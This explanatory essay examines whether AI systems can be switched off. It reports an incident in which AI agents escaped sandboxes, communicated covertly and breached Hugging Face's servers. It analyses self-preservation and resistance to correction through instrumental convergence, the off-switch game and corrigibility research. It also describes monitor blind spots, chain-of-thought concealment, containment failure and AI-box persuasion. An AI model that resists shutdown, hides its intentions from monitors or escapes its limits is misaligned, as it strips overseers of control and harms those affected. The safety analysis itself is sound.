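Politicians and businessmen have stated this view more briefly. In an interview broadcast by the British channel GB News on 3 September 2026, Bev Turner asked Donald Trump whether AI might turn against humanity. According to Standart's *Тръмп издаде голямата "малка" тайна за изкуствения интелект*, a Bulgarian report on the interview, he replied that it would be fun and that we "always have something to stop them", which he described as "a little gear". He did not say what the gear was. Scribner (2026) pointed out in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* that there is no red button that can shut off AI.

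Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said on NBC's *Meet the Press* on 27 September that AI systems have not yet reached the point where they "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down". *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) quoted him as adding that the discussion of kill switches shows "how nontechnical various people are".

Gates's claim that AI was not grabbing computers autonomously was already doubtful when he made it. In July, OpenAI's agents had taken control of servers at Hugging Face and of a computing cluster at OpenAI itself, and OpenAI says no human directed them to take such actions. His claim that AI could be shut down is better supported, because OpenAI did shut the activity down. Gates also said "not yet", so he was not predicting what later systems would do.

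### The four steps in turning a system off

"We can turn it off" sounds like a single action, but people have to do four things:

1. Limit the system's reach, so that it can do only so much damage before anyone intervenes.
2. Notice that something is wrong.
3. Decide to act, which takes someone with both the authority and the willingness to stop the system.
4. Stop every running copy.

The assurance holds only if all four work in time. In theory, perfect limits would make the other three unnecessary, but an agent that can't reach anything can't do much useful work. OpenAI's sandboxes, for example, had to let agents install software, and the agents used that access to reach the internet.

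The dependence argument supports only the last step, and only for machines whose power supply people control. It gives no reason to think that anyone will notice a problem or be willing to cut the power. Trump's remark has the same limit, if he had a real device in mind. Gates's remark also concerns the last step, since he was talking about systems that refuse to stop.

Gyges also argues that there are no rogue AIs, only ones that somebody forgot to turn off or wasn't paying attention to, and that the remedy is to make people watch them, as people already watch airlines, pharmacists, banks and power plants. Gyges offers this as reassurance, but it is also a concession that an off switch doesn't help people who don't know they need to use it.

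Gyges credits better supervision for the lack of another big incident since July. Supervision does seem to have improved, but it has continued to reveal problems. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *'A billion deaths'* that OpenAI had paused training for the second time in less than three months while it looked for ways to keep agents within the boundaries researchers had set.

### OpenAI's emergency procedure

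The July break-in is a good test of the four steps because OpenAI has published a timeline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an unauthorised message board and that agents had reached the internet when they shouldn't have. On 5 July the company opened a security incident after heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service. The leaders handling it did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. Staff rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed.

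The agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, and Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and the company began stopping the test runs that day. It connected them to Hugging Face on 20 July and later quarantined the weights, or numerical parameters, of the model mainly responsible.

The limits failed, and staff noticed something early but did not grasp its importance or act on it. Switching off was easy by comparison, which somewhat supports people who say that humans can stop today's systems, but being able to stop them did Hugging Face very little good.

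OpenAI's new procedure mostly covers detecting problems and deciding whether to pause. A monitoring system reads the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem, and pages researchers and security engineers when it detects misaligned or dangerous actions. After the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also described a 30-minute limit for the tools to issue an alert after detecting something. If both steps take the full time allowed, the pause comes an hour after detection.

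The most useful part of this rule is probably that, when people are unsure, a run must stop unless someone shows that the danger isn't real. This makes it harder for a worried engineer to wait for more evidence or for a manager to put off the decision.

Pausing Claude within an hour might have been fast enough in the GTG-1002 spying campaign, where it took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness. Faster agents would leave less time to intervene. OpenAI says it eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

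The procedure also depends on where the monitors run, and they did not cover the tests that led to the July break-in. For models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitors during all testing with tools and all reinforcement learning (training through rewards) with tools. For models in the class of its more powerful Astra, it also requires them during all other use with tools. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had already studied that incident closely, and it warns that the next one may look different.

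More basically, a model's chain of thought doesn't always reflect its actual goals, according to research cited by Fortune, including work at Anthropic. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company knew of the problem and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. Anthropic has also tested its own monitors on 40 simulated attacks. Scribner reported that the monitors missed 20 of them in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. Having people watch AI systems is clearly harder than it sounds, although ordinary misbehaviour may be easier to spot than attacks that researchers devised to be difficult.

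### Stopping every copy

Large AI systems run on many computers, so pulling one plug would not stop them. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) pointed out that Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres. This is manageable while one company controls all the machines. Antena 3's *„Adevărata problemă nu e AI-ul care acționează de unul singur* reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said most AI companies, including his own, have various ways of stopping their systems, though he added that lawmakers might need to make such a mechanism compulsory.

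Businesses that use agents can buy tools for the same purpose. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator stop a single request, one agent or a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs to keep working. According to MuleSoft's own description, the stop order holds even if an agent tries to get around it.

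Stopping copies outside the owner's control, whether stolen or made by the system itself, requires a different method. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed one that uses AI chips that work only with a valid authorisation, which it called an "operating license". If the authorities withheld the licence, the chip would stop, and so would any AI running on it. In principle, officials could stop a hidden copy without finding it by withdrawing the licences of every chip it might be using. But this would also stop everything else running on those chips, so to shut down only the copy, officials would still need to know where it was.

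Versions of this technology exist, but Scribner reports that the think tank says engineers would have to harden them against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to the chips would also have to make sure that every cutting-edge chip had the mechanism, since a system could otherwise run on chips without it. The millions of chips already in use would presumably keep working without a licence until their owners replaced them.

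### RAND's three options against a rogue AI

Michael Vermeer, the RAND researcher who regards predictions of extinction as "prophecies", has also studied what a government could do if a dangerous system had already spread around the world. He told Vox that people discussing such scenarios "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work or would create as many problems as they solved.

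In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three options, chosen because they might work worldwide and the United States could carry them out quickly and alone. He assumed an extreme opponent, an AI that threatens humanity or the survival of the US government and may be able to function without human maintainers. He therefore did not assume the dependence on humans that Gyges relies on.

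The most violent option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground, creating electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics and power grids. Nobody knows how well this would work against data centres, because buildings shield their contents. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field's strength tenfold. Each detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering even a tenth of the Earth's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 detonations. The pulses would also cripple the electricity and communications that people would need to keep fighting the AI, and other nuclear powers could mistake the operation for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer thinks it very unlikely that all the conditions for success could hold.

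Governments might instead try to shut down the internet, to keep the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. They could disrupt the system that routes traffic between networks, or the domain name system, which turns readable names into numerical addresses. They could also physically disconnect exchanges and cables. The domain name system looks the most practical target, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States and the other three are in allied countries. But stored copies of its records would keep most lookups working for up to a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Routing would be harder to disrupt because it depends on many companies outside the United States. The physical network has more than 1,000 exchanges and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private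 links, and Vermeer considers it impossible to disconnect all of it in a reasonable time.

A shutdown would badly harm finance, public safety, traffic control and military operations. It also wouldn't remove the AI from any computer. People would still have to do that, and organise the work without the internet.

The last option is to send other AI programs after the rogue one. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and a "hunter/killer" AI, which would find the rogue and delete it. The hunter might have an advantage because it could openly use whole data centres, while the rogue would have only the computing power it could steal. But a program strong enough to win might need so much independence that humans could lose control of it too. Vermeer would ideally give the vermin a kill switch,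 but the rogue AI might discover the switch and use it.

Vermeer finds these programs more promising than pulses or a shutdown, though nobody has built one for this purpose. He suggests using the options in layers, with nuclear pulses as the last resort, but doubts that even this would be enough. He concludes that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing one is extremely important.

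His paper leaves open whether people can switch AI off, because it deliberately excludes local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. He says these would probably work better when authorities can identify specific targets. His analysis mainly counts against plans to stop a system after it has spread. The case for containment is much stronger if people act while the copies are still few and in known places, which again depends mostly on their noticing the problem and deciding to act.

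### The cost of switching off

People also depend on AI, a fact missing from the dependence argument. The more businesses and public services rely on a system, the more damage a shutdown does and the harder it becomes to order one. Gary Barlet, an executive at the security company Illumio, said in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that losing a model could disrupt companies' work overnight. He thinks using a kill switch too readily or without clear standards could itself cause economic harm.

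Many organisations also lack a tested way to stop the agents they use. The software company Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% of their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast.

The usual answer is that organisations can prevent much of this loss by planning ahead. Darren Guccione, chief executive of Keeper Security, recommends listing where they use AI models in critical work and which providers they rely on, then preparing a fallback for their most important processes. Barlet adds that they should avoid depending on a single provider. A hospital that can return to paper records for a day loses much less from a shutdown than one that cannot. Smaller companies are worse off because they are more likely to depend on the same few models and less able to pay for alternatives.

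People can also stop part of a system. Halting one agent is a far less frightening decision than cutting off every customer. It also does less harm if the alarm was false, so people are more willing to act on doubtful evidence.

These answers work well for a fault in a single product, but less well if the fault affects models from several companies, since the fallback may then be unsafe too. OpenAI has shown that a company will sometimes accept a serious setback. It paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer and reported significant expense and delays to its research. But it was stopping its own research, and no company has yet had to cut off hundreds of millions of users because of a warning that might be wrong.

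In the most serious cases, a government might have to decide how to respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants played members of the US National Security Council and recommended a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A real council would have to weigh the harm from the attack against the harm from its own response, probably with very incomplete information about both.

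### Why Gates prefers monitoring

EURweb's *Bill Gates Warns AI Could Cause a Billion Deaths* quotes Gates as saying that he "would never want to say I'm against" a kill switch. But he thinks a switch would not prevent the disasters he fears most, because the imminent risk comes from people who use AI to commit cyberattacks or make biological weapons. To stop them, he said, "you need insight and records of what's being done". He wants governments to require AI companies to monitor their advanced models and keep such records, which he thinks would add some cost without slowing development much.

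This makes sense for misuse. When a criminal uses a model, it may still work as its makers expect for everyone else. A company can't sensibly shut the model down for all its customers, and even if it did, the criminal might already have what he needed. Records could help the company find the account responsible.

Osmonbekov quotes Gates as saying that AI's ability to help a bioterrorist kill hundreds of millions of people "exists today", a claim that goes further than the public evidence. The laboratory trial with novices found no evidence of such help, although it tested models from 2025. The case for records doesn't depend on Gates's estimate, since Anthropic has already documented plenty of less extreme misuse.

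Monitoring also has limits. Companies can't watch a model that someone downloads and runs privately, and Gates himself wishes it were easier to tell good intent from bad. Warnings also have to reach someone who will act on them. OpenAI saw warning signs in May, six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Its reforms therefore include clearer rules about which teams must respond to a warning and who can stop a run.

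## Why a system with goals might resist being switched off

A program that chooses actions by how well they serve a goal might resist being switched off, because it can't serve the goal once it is off. People who trust the off switch usually assume that the system won't resist, which is a safer assumption about a simple appliance than about such a program. If this reasoning is right, a system could have a reason to resist people even if everyone who built and used it meant well.

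### Survival as a means to an end

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist attempts to turn it off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

A robot whose goal counts only chess games picks whatever action it expects to lead to the most good chess. If somebody unplugs it, it will play no more chess. So if it can easily prevent the unplugging, it expects more chess from doing so than from allowing it. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, added that a robot that expected the roboticist to keep trying would have a reason to stop him permanently. Nothing in the robot's goal weighs against murder.

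Nobody has to program the robot to value its own survival. Omohundro called self-protection a "drive" and thought the same logic would lead the robot to acquire resources and resist changes to its goal. A system whose goal was to turn itself off would not resist being switched off, but Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, considered such goals irrelevant to most real systems.

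The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general idea instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with a final goal. Bostrom argues that some instrumental goals help with a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The five he lists are preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. If he is right, people can predict something about a very capable system without knowing its final goals. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a much larger audience.

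Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people fill out their tax returns, he pointed out, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. They do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with other things they want. He also noted that software can make exact copies of itself, so a program may have little reason to protect any particular copy as long as something with the same goal carries on. Such a program might let people switch off one copy and still resist having its goal changed.

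Stuart Russell's version of the argument is the best known. A robot whose only task is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay on because, as he put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The order is plainly harmless, and the argument doesn't require the robot to hate anyone, fear death or be conscious. Similarly, a chess program protects its king because losing the king ends the game, and it doesn't need to care about the king to do so.

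The Internet Governance Project finds it reassuring that machines only serve objectives people set. This worries Omohundro because a simple objective leaves out nearly everything else people care about, and a system has no reason to protect those things.

*AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's paper, divides his thesis into a weak claim, that a generic AI design could end up with these drives, and a strong one, that it very likely would. It finds strong evidence in the paper for the weak claim. The chess robot shows that a harmless goal can lead to dangerous behaviour, but one imagined example isn't enough to estimate how often that would happen.

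### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned the problem into a simple game to find out when a robot would leave its switch alone. Russell was one of the authors. The robot is considering an action that is worth some amount, U, to a human. It tries to do what is best for her, but it doesn't know U. It knows only how likely the different values of U are. It has three options:

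- Act without asking, which yields U.
- Switch itself off, which yields 0.
- Tell the human its plan and wait. She can let it go ahead, which yields U, or switch it off, which yields 0.

Suppose the human is rational, which here means that she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. If the robot defers to her, the result is always the larger of U and 0. On average that comes to E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the average weighted by probability. If the robot decides alone, it has to choose before it knows U, so the best it can do is the larger of U's average and 0. The value of deferring is the difference:

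**Value of deferring = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)**

This is never negative, since more information can't make a choice worse on average. It is greater than zero whenever the robot is uncertain whether U is positive or negative.

For example, suppose a robot is deciding whether to clear out its owner's garage. It believes there is a 90% chance that the boxes contain only junk, which would make clearing them out worth +10, and a 10% chance that they contain family photographs, which would make it worth −20. If the robot acts without asking, the average result is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. If it asks, the owner approves when the boxes are junk and stops it when they aren't, so the average is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Asking is worth 2 more because the owner prevents an average loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2.

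If the owner decides wrongly 30% of the time, she approves only 70% of the good clearances, which contributes 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.3. She also approves 30% of the bad ones, which contributes 0.1 × 0.3 × (−20) = −0.6. Asking now yields 5.7, so the robot does better by acting without her.

| How the owner decides | If the robot asks | If the robot acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Always correctly | 9 | 7 |
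| Wrongly 30% of the time | 5.7 | 7 |
| Stops every bad clearance, but also 30% of the good ones | 6.3 | 7 |
| By tossing a coin | 3.5 | 7 |

The robot stops asking once the owner's error rate passes about 18%. The owner in the third row never allows a disaster, but she is so cautious that the robot still has a reason to bypass her. In this example, most of the damage from human error comes from stopping good actions.

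If the robot is certain of U, the value of its action to its owner, it gains nothing by deferring to her, even if her judgment is perfect, because she can't tell it anything new. If it is certain that clearing the garage is worth +10, and she would wrongly switch it off 10% of the time, asking her first yields 9 on average and acting without asking yields 10. A robot that is sure of its objective therefore leaves the switch alone only if it believes that people never make mistakes.

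Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model of human error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They also assumed that the robot's beliefs about U form a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The value of deferring is then

**σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(override)**

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, and π′ is how quickly that probability rises as the action gets better. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the human's decisions closely follow the action's real value. The second is large when the robot is confident and the human often overrules it. The paper's example of a robot that should not defer is a self-driving car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, since it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

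The obvious remedy is to build robots that are unsure what people want. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that when the human is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper therefore warns against building AI on machine-learning models that ignore uncertainty. But a robot that has no idea what its owner wants won't know which actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that adding more uncertainty than the evidence justifies makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from.

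The game is also highly simplified, since it is played only once and the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with another way to learn U might disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

A system with goals will therefore not inevitably resist being switched off. But the robot in the game defers to people because it expects them to judge well, not because they are in charge. That seems a poor basis for controlling systems that may come to judge many things better than people do and may recognize this.

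### Carey's faulty robot

People most need an off switch when something has gone wrong inside the machine, but Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, pointed out that the result of the off-switch game may fail then. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a framework in which a robot learns what a human values by observing her.) The result assumes that the robot draws correct conclusions from the human's actions, and a programming error can make that assumption false.

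In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the other half. The robot doesn't know which kind of person it is working for. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has put a plus sign where a minus sign belongs. With that error, the robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It is still uncertain about the person, but both values are greater than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever she tells it.

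The fault and the −50 coincide in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5. The human can't gain more than 2 in any other case, so the robot does more harm than good on average. Letting her order a shutdown after the risky action has begun doesn't help, because the faulty robot still calculates that carrying on is worth more than stopping.

Carey then went through some possible repairs:

- **Forced shutdown.** Programmers can make the robot obey a shutdown order whatever it calculates. The human can then ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it does something else, which yields 0.9 on average. But if the robot can avoid the situation in which the order works, the faulty version will avoid it.
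- **A large reward for shutting down.** The robot no longer avoids the switch, but a robot without the fault now shuts down too, so it is useless.
- **Indifference.** Programmers can reward the robot for shutting down with exactly what it would have expected from carrying on. In Carey's simple version, this works if avoiding the switch costs the robot something. It fails if avoiding the switch brings even a tiny benefit, for instance because the robot can use the switch's parts for something else.

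Carey concluded that the theorems about deferring cannot replace a working shutdown button. His example is as contrived as the off-switch game, and he chose its numbers to make his point. But a sign error is an ordinary mistake, and he thought others, such as a wrong prior belief about what people value, could have the same effect.

*Human Control* (2023) later proved that a robot that learns human values will accept shutdown if four conditions hold. Two of them are that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the robot knows everything the human has observed. The second could easily fail in an emergency, because the human may have noticed something the robot has not.

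An agent is "corrigible" if it accepts correction, and an influential 2015 paper gave five criteria for this. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proved that no agent that simply maximises one running total of reward can meet all five in every environment of a certain class, where environments offer chances to shut down and to tamper with the agent's own reward. It proposes giving the agent several rewards in a strict order, so that safety always comes before the task. The problem may therefore have an engineering solution, but engineers would have to build it deliberately.

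### The exchange between LeCun, Zador and Russell

In 2019 Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published "Don't Fear the Terminator" in *Scientific American*. They argued that people overestimate the threat of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Intelligence, they wrote, "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". Russell and others replied on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion.

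Russell answered with the example of a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. Suppose a human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Its best plan includes pressing the button, however unlikely the human is to interfere. Russell stressed that nobody had given the robot any hatred, desire for power or survival instinct. This seems to answer the claim about drives completely. LeCun and Zador had shown only that a system need not want power for its own sake, and Omohundro and Bostrom had never said that it would.

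One of LeCun's stronger arguments is that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to stay on. This limits the argument that a system with goals might resist being switched off, since a system that has finished its task may have nothing left to protect. Bostrom had discussed a possible exception in 2012. An agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips might keep checking its count forever, because each check makes success very slightly more certain. But it would do so only if it had nothing better to do and checking had no downside, so a small penalty for wasted effort might be enough to stop it.

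LeCun also said that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He compared the coffee robot to a car without brakes, which would kill people but nobody would build. If a safeguard failed, he said, people could correct the objective, attack the machine physically or build another machine to defeat it. He argued that controlling AI should be easier than controlling people, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, while people can be influenced only through education and laws.

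Russell replied that companies already give powerful systems the wrong objectives. He cited LeCun's own example of Facebook, which used to maximise clicks and stopped when bad side effects appeared. LeCun saw this as normal engineering, but Russell thought it showed that a capable company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people.

The Facebook example supports both of them. The company made the mistake and corrected it, but its system had no way to prevent the correction, whereas the coffee robot does. LeCun's plan to update objectives as problems appear therefore depends on the system accepting the update, but Bostrom lists resistance to changed goals among the convergent instrumental goals. LeCun was also too confident that designers will always build in safeguards, since OpenAI disabled guardrails for the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

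Zador questioned whether attacking people would be a good plan, because humans might retaliate or might have built robots to protect them. He compared the killer coffee robot to someone who, asked for two numbers that add up to 4, chooses 642 and −638, which is a valid solution but not a natural or likely one. He added that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of attacking people. Russell pointed out that a robot that nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid.

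Shulman (2010) had already made Zador's point about what an AI stands to lose. He argued that an AI with a plausible but uncertain chance of defeating humanity would have less motive to try, because it would lose a lot by failing and cooperation might serve it better. He suggested that if nobody can make an AI reliably safe, it might still help to build systems whose demands people could easily satisfy. His argument weakens the case for expecting violence from a moderately capable system. It gives much less reason to doubt that a system would resist in quieter ways, such as hiding an error that would lead operators to shut it down, because these carry less risk for the system.

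Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, thought the dispute came down to whether people can deal with imperfect objectives. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell would not take that risk with humanity's existence. Bengio also worried that one greedy or foolish person might release a dangerous system even if everyone else took precautions. LeCun's defence relies on designers being competent and careful, so it is unlikely to reassure anyone who doubts that all of them will be.

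### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Russell's coffee robot is a single example that he devised. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines how common such cases are.

An agent can have reason to stay on even if no one put a preference for survival into its rewards. Suppose an agent will end up in one of four final states and stay there. One of them is "off", and the agent can reach the other three only by staying on. The four states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, in any order. "Off" has the highest reward in six of the 24 possible orders, so the agent should shut down in those six cases and stay on in the other 18.

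Turner and colleagues proved much more general results about Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model in which an agent's actions move it from state to state and a reward function sets the reward it collects in each. When the options that follow one choice include a copy of the options that follow another, plus some extra ones, the first choice is best under more reward functions. Shutdown typically leaves an agent with only one option, so in many environments avoiding it is best under most reward functions.

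They define an agent's power in a state as roughly how well it could do from there on average, across many reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, because the better of two random numbers averages 2/3. An agent seeks power when it moves to states with higher power, even if it doesn't know or care that it is doing so.

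In the theorems, the tendency to avoid shutdown follows from the structure of the environment, so the worry does not rest entirely on treating machines like people. But the theorems' assumptions limit how far they apply to real AI systems. They cover optimal policies, meaning perfect plans for collecting reward, and they hold for most reward functions rather than all of them. An agent rewarded only for being off, for example, would shut down at once. Turner and colleagues made no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI might become plausible.

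A count of possible goals may also be a poor guide to the goals that companies will produce. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but most books are not, because authors don't choose letters at random, and developers don't choose goals at random either. If developers reliably trained systems to stop when asked, it wouldn't matter that most other reward functions favour staying on. Turner himself, writing as TurnTrout, made a related complaint about the 2019 exchange in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*. He said the participants should have debated how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, or that a system learns to do it, given their beliefs about its likely objectives.

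Philosophers have criticised the inference from these results to catastrophe. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow supposed that an agent's desires were random and used decision theory to work out which choices they would favour. He found a tendency toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires and allow more choices later, but no tendency toward the other items on Bostrom's list. He concluded that this is at best weak support for the prediction that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe. David Thorstad argued in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* that the leading theorems do not show that artificial agents are likely to seek power in a way that would disempower humanity.

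These criticisms weaken the prediction of catastrophe more than the narrower claim that a system with goals might resist being switched off. The tendency Gallow describes, to keep choices open, could lead a system to avoid shutdown, since a switched-off system has no more choices to make. But that tendency may be weak, and a system may avoid shutdown without threatening humanity.

### When the argument applies to a trained model

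Engineers adjust a modern language model's parameters until it behaves well in training, rather than writing in a goal as Omohundro imagined for his chess robot. It is hard to find out what, if anything, the model pursues afterwards. LeCun said in 2019 that AI systems are trained in advance to optimise an objective and then carry out tasks "with no regards to the objective". According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, Turner has also argued that reward is not what trained systems optimise. So someone can accept every theorem about agents that maximise reward and still doubt that those theorems apply to a chatbot.

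For the argument to apply to a trained model, several things must be true:

1. The model chooses actions at least partly because of the results it predicts. If it only repeats patterns from its training, it has no goal for a shutdown to frustrate.
2. Its goal is still unfinished when someone wants to switch it off. A model that cares only about its current reply has little to lose afterwards.
3. It can recognise that a shutdown is coming and would interfere with the goal.
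4. It has some way to prevent the shutdown, and expects this to succeed at an acceptable cost.
5. Nothing else it has learned, such as a habit of obeying its operators, outweighs the benefit of staying on.

None of these conditions requires consciousness, and a model could meet them in some situations and not in others. Agents are more likely than chatbots to meet them. An agent halfway through a week of programming has an unfinished task and may have access to the computer that would be used to stop it.

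Developers can influence the fifth condition most directly, but it is difficult to check because good behaviour in training is compatible with many goals. A model might have learned to obey its operators or to finish its tasks, and in training both goals would usually have produced the same behaviour. *The Veto Variable* cites a formal argument by Krakovna and Kramar (2023) that an agent that learns one of these compatible goals "is likely to take actions that avoid shutdown in a new situation". This brings the theory closer to trained systems, although it still assumes that the agent has learned a goal. *The Veto Variable* leaves open whether the most advanced models represent shutdown as something to avoid at all.

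Researchers can test models by telling them that a shutdown is coming and watching what they do. A model that resists may be following Omohundro's reasoning, or it may have learned from science fiction that robots resist shutdown. Anyone trying to switch it off faces much the same problem either way. The cause matters more to developers, because making a model less certain of its goals, as "The Off-Switch Game" recommends, may do nothing to change a habit learned from stories.

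## Why containment may fail when a system acts in the world

An AI system with a reason to resist being switched off can't act on that reason unless it can affect something outside its computer. Sealing it in is the obvious precaution, but a perfectly sealed system is useless to the people who built it, and each change that makes it more useful also gives it another way to affect them.

### A leakproof world

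In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered a very strict form of containment. Researchers would develop advanced AI in a virtual world whose laws allow nothing inside it to affect anything outside. They could watch how the systems behaved in many environments before deciding whether to give them access to the real world.

Chalmers concluded that a leakproof simulated world is impossible, or at least pointless. People have to observe the simulation to learn from it, and what they see may change what they do. They would presumably also keep a way to let a system out, because many of the benefits depend on it. A system that could talk to them might promise to cure diseases or to save people who would otherwise die in the coming months. Even without talking, a system that had read enough human writing could work out how to behave so that anyone watching would want to release it.

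The researchers would therefore have to stop information from getting in as well as out, and even the design of the virtual world might contain clues about its makers. Today's language models do not meet this requirement because companies train them on enormous amounts of human writing.

Chalmers thought that a system far more intelligent than humans would almost certainly escape if it wanted to. He still recommended virtual worlds for earlier and weaker systems, because researchers could study them there at less risk than robots. If a system turned out badly, they could leave it in isolation. He was reluctant to have them switch off the simulation, because this would be a form of genocide if the systems inside were conscious. He suggested running it more slowly instead while people worked on something else.

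### A machine that only answers questions

A less strict design lets the AI communicate but not act. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines an "oracle", which does nothing in the world except answer questions, and finds that even this narrow design presents considerable difficulties.

An oracle can affect the world because people act on its answers. It might flatter, bribe or blackmail the people who question it, or pretend to be kind until they trust it with more. It could also give advice that works as promised but has a side effect nobody noticed. If engineers ask it to design a factory and don't fully understand the design, they may build something they didn't want.

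Limiting the length of an oracle's answers can reduce this danger. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, suggested in 2012 that an AI might answer only yes or no. Each answer carries one bit of information, so the oracle would need about eight million of them to send a one-megabyte blueprint. This makes it much harder to smuggle out a complicated plan, but people could still die if the oracle gave even one false "yes" when asked whether a drug is safe. The restriction also removes most of the reason for having an oracle, since nobody can get an explanation or a new design from it.

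### The AI-box role-plays

People who wanted to seal an AI in often said they could refuse to let it out, whatever it told them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for warning about superintelligence, offered to test this by playing the AI. The other player, the gatekeeper, had to talk to him in a private text chat for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper still refused to release him, Yudkowsky would pay $10, or $20 in the second game. He played Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean that July, and both let him out.

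After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote rules for anyone else who wanted to try. The AI player can't offer real money, and can't win by trickery, because the gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. The gatekeeper can argue, drop out of character or just keep saying no, but can't stop talking before the time is up. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, both players assume the AI has supplied one. Neither player may reveal anything but the result unless the other agrees.

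People then offered Yudkowsky thousands of dollars to play. He played three more games, won the first and lost the next two, then gave up, saying he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. In total, he had won three games out of five.

Other players of the AI box game have also had mixed results. Tuxedage reported one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is an account by a player who had expected to win.

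Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He kept the conversations secret so that nobody could read the winning argument and claim that it wouldn't have worked on them. But without transcripts, nobody can tell whether he won by a method that a real AI could use. The gatekeeper might have given in after two hours of abuse that the rules required him to sit through, or decided that losing would help warn the public about AI. A real gatekeeper could leave the room and would have far more than $10 at stake, but a real AI might have a real cure to offer.

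The games are evidence that a person who has firmly decided to refuse can be talked out of it. We can learn very little from them about how often this would happen, because there were few games and the players volunteered. A superintelligence might be much more persuasive than Yudkowsky, but a careful company could also resist persuasion better than a lone volunteer, for instance by requiring several people to agree before anyone releases a system.

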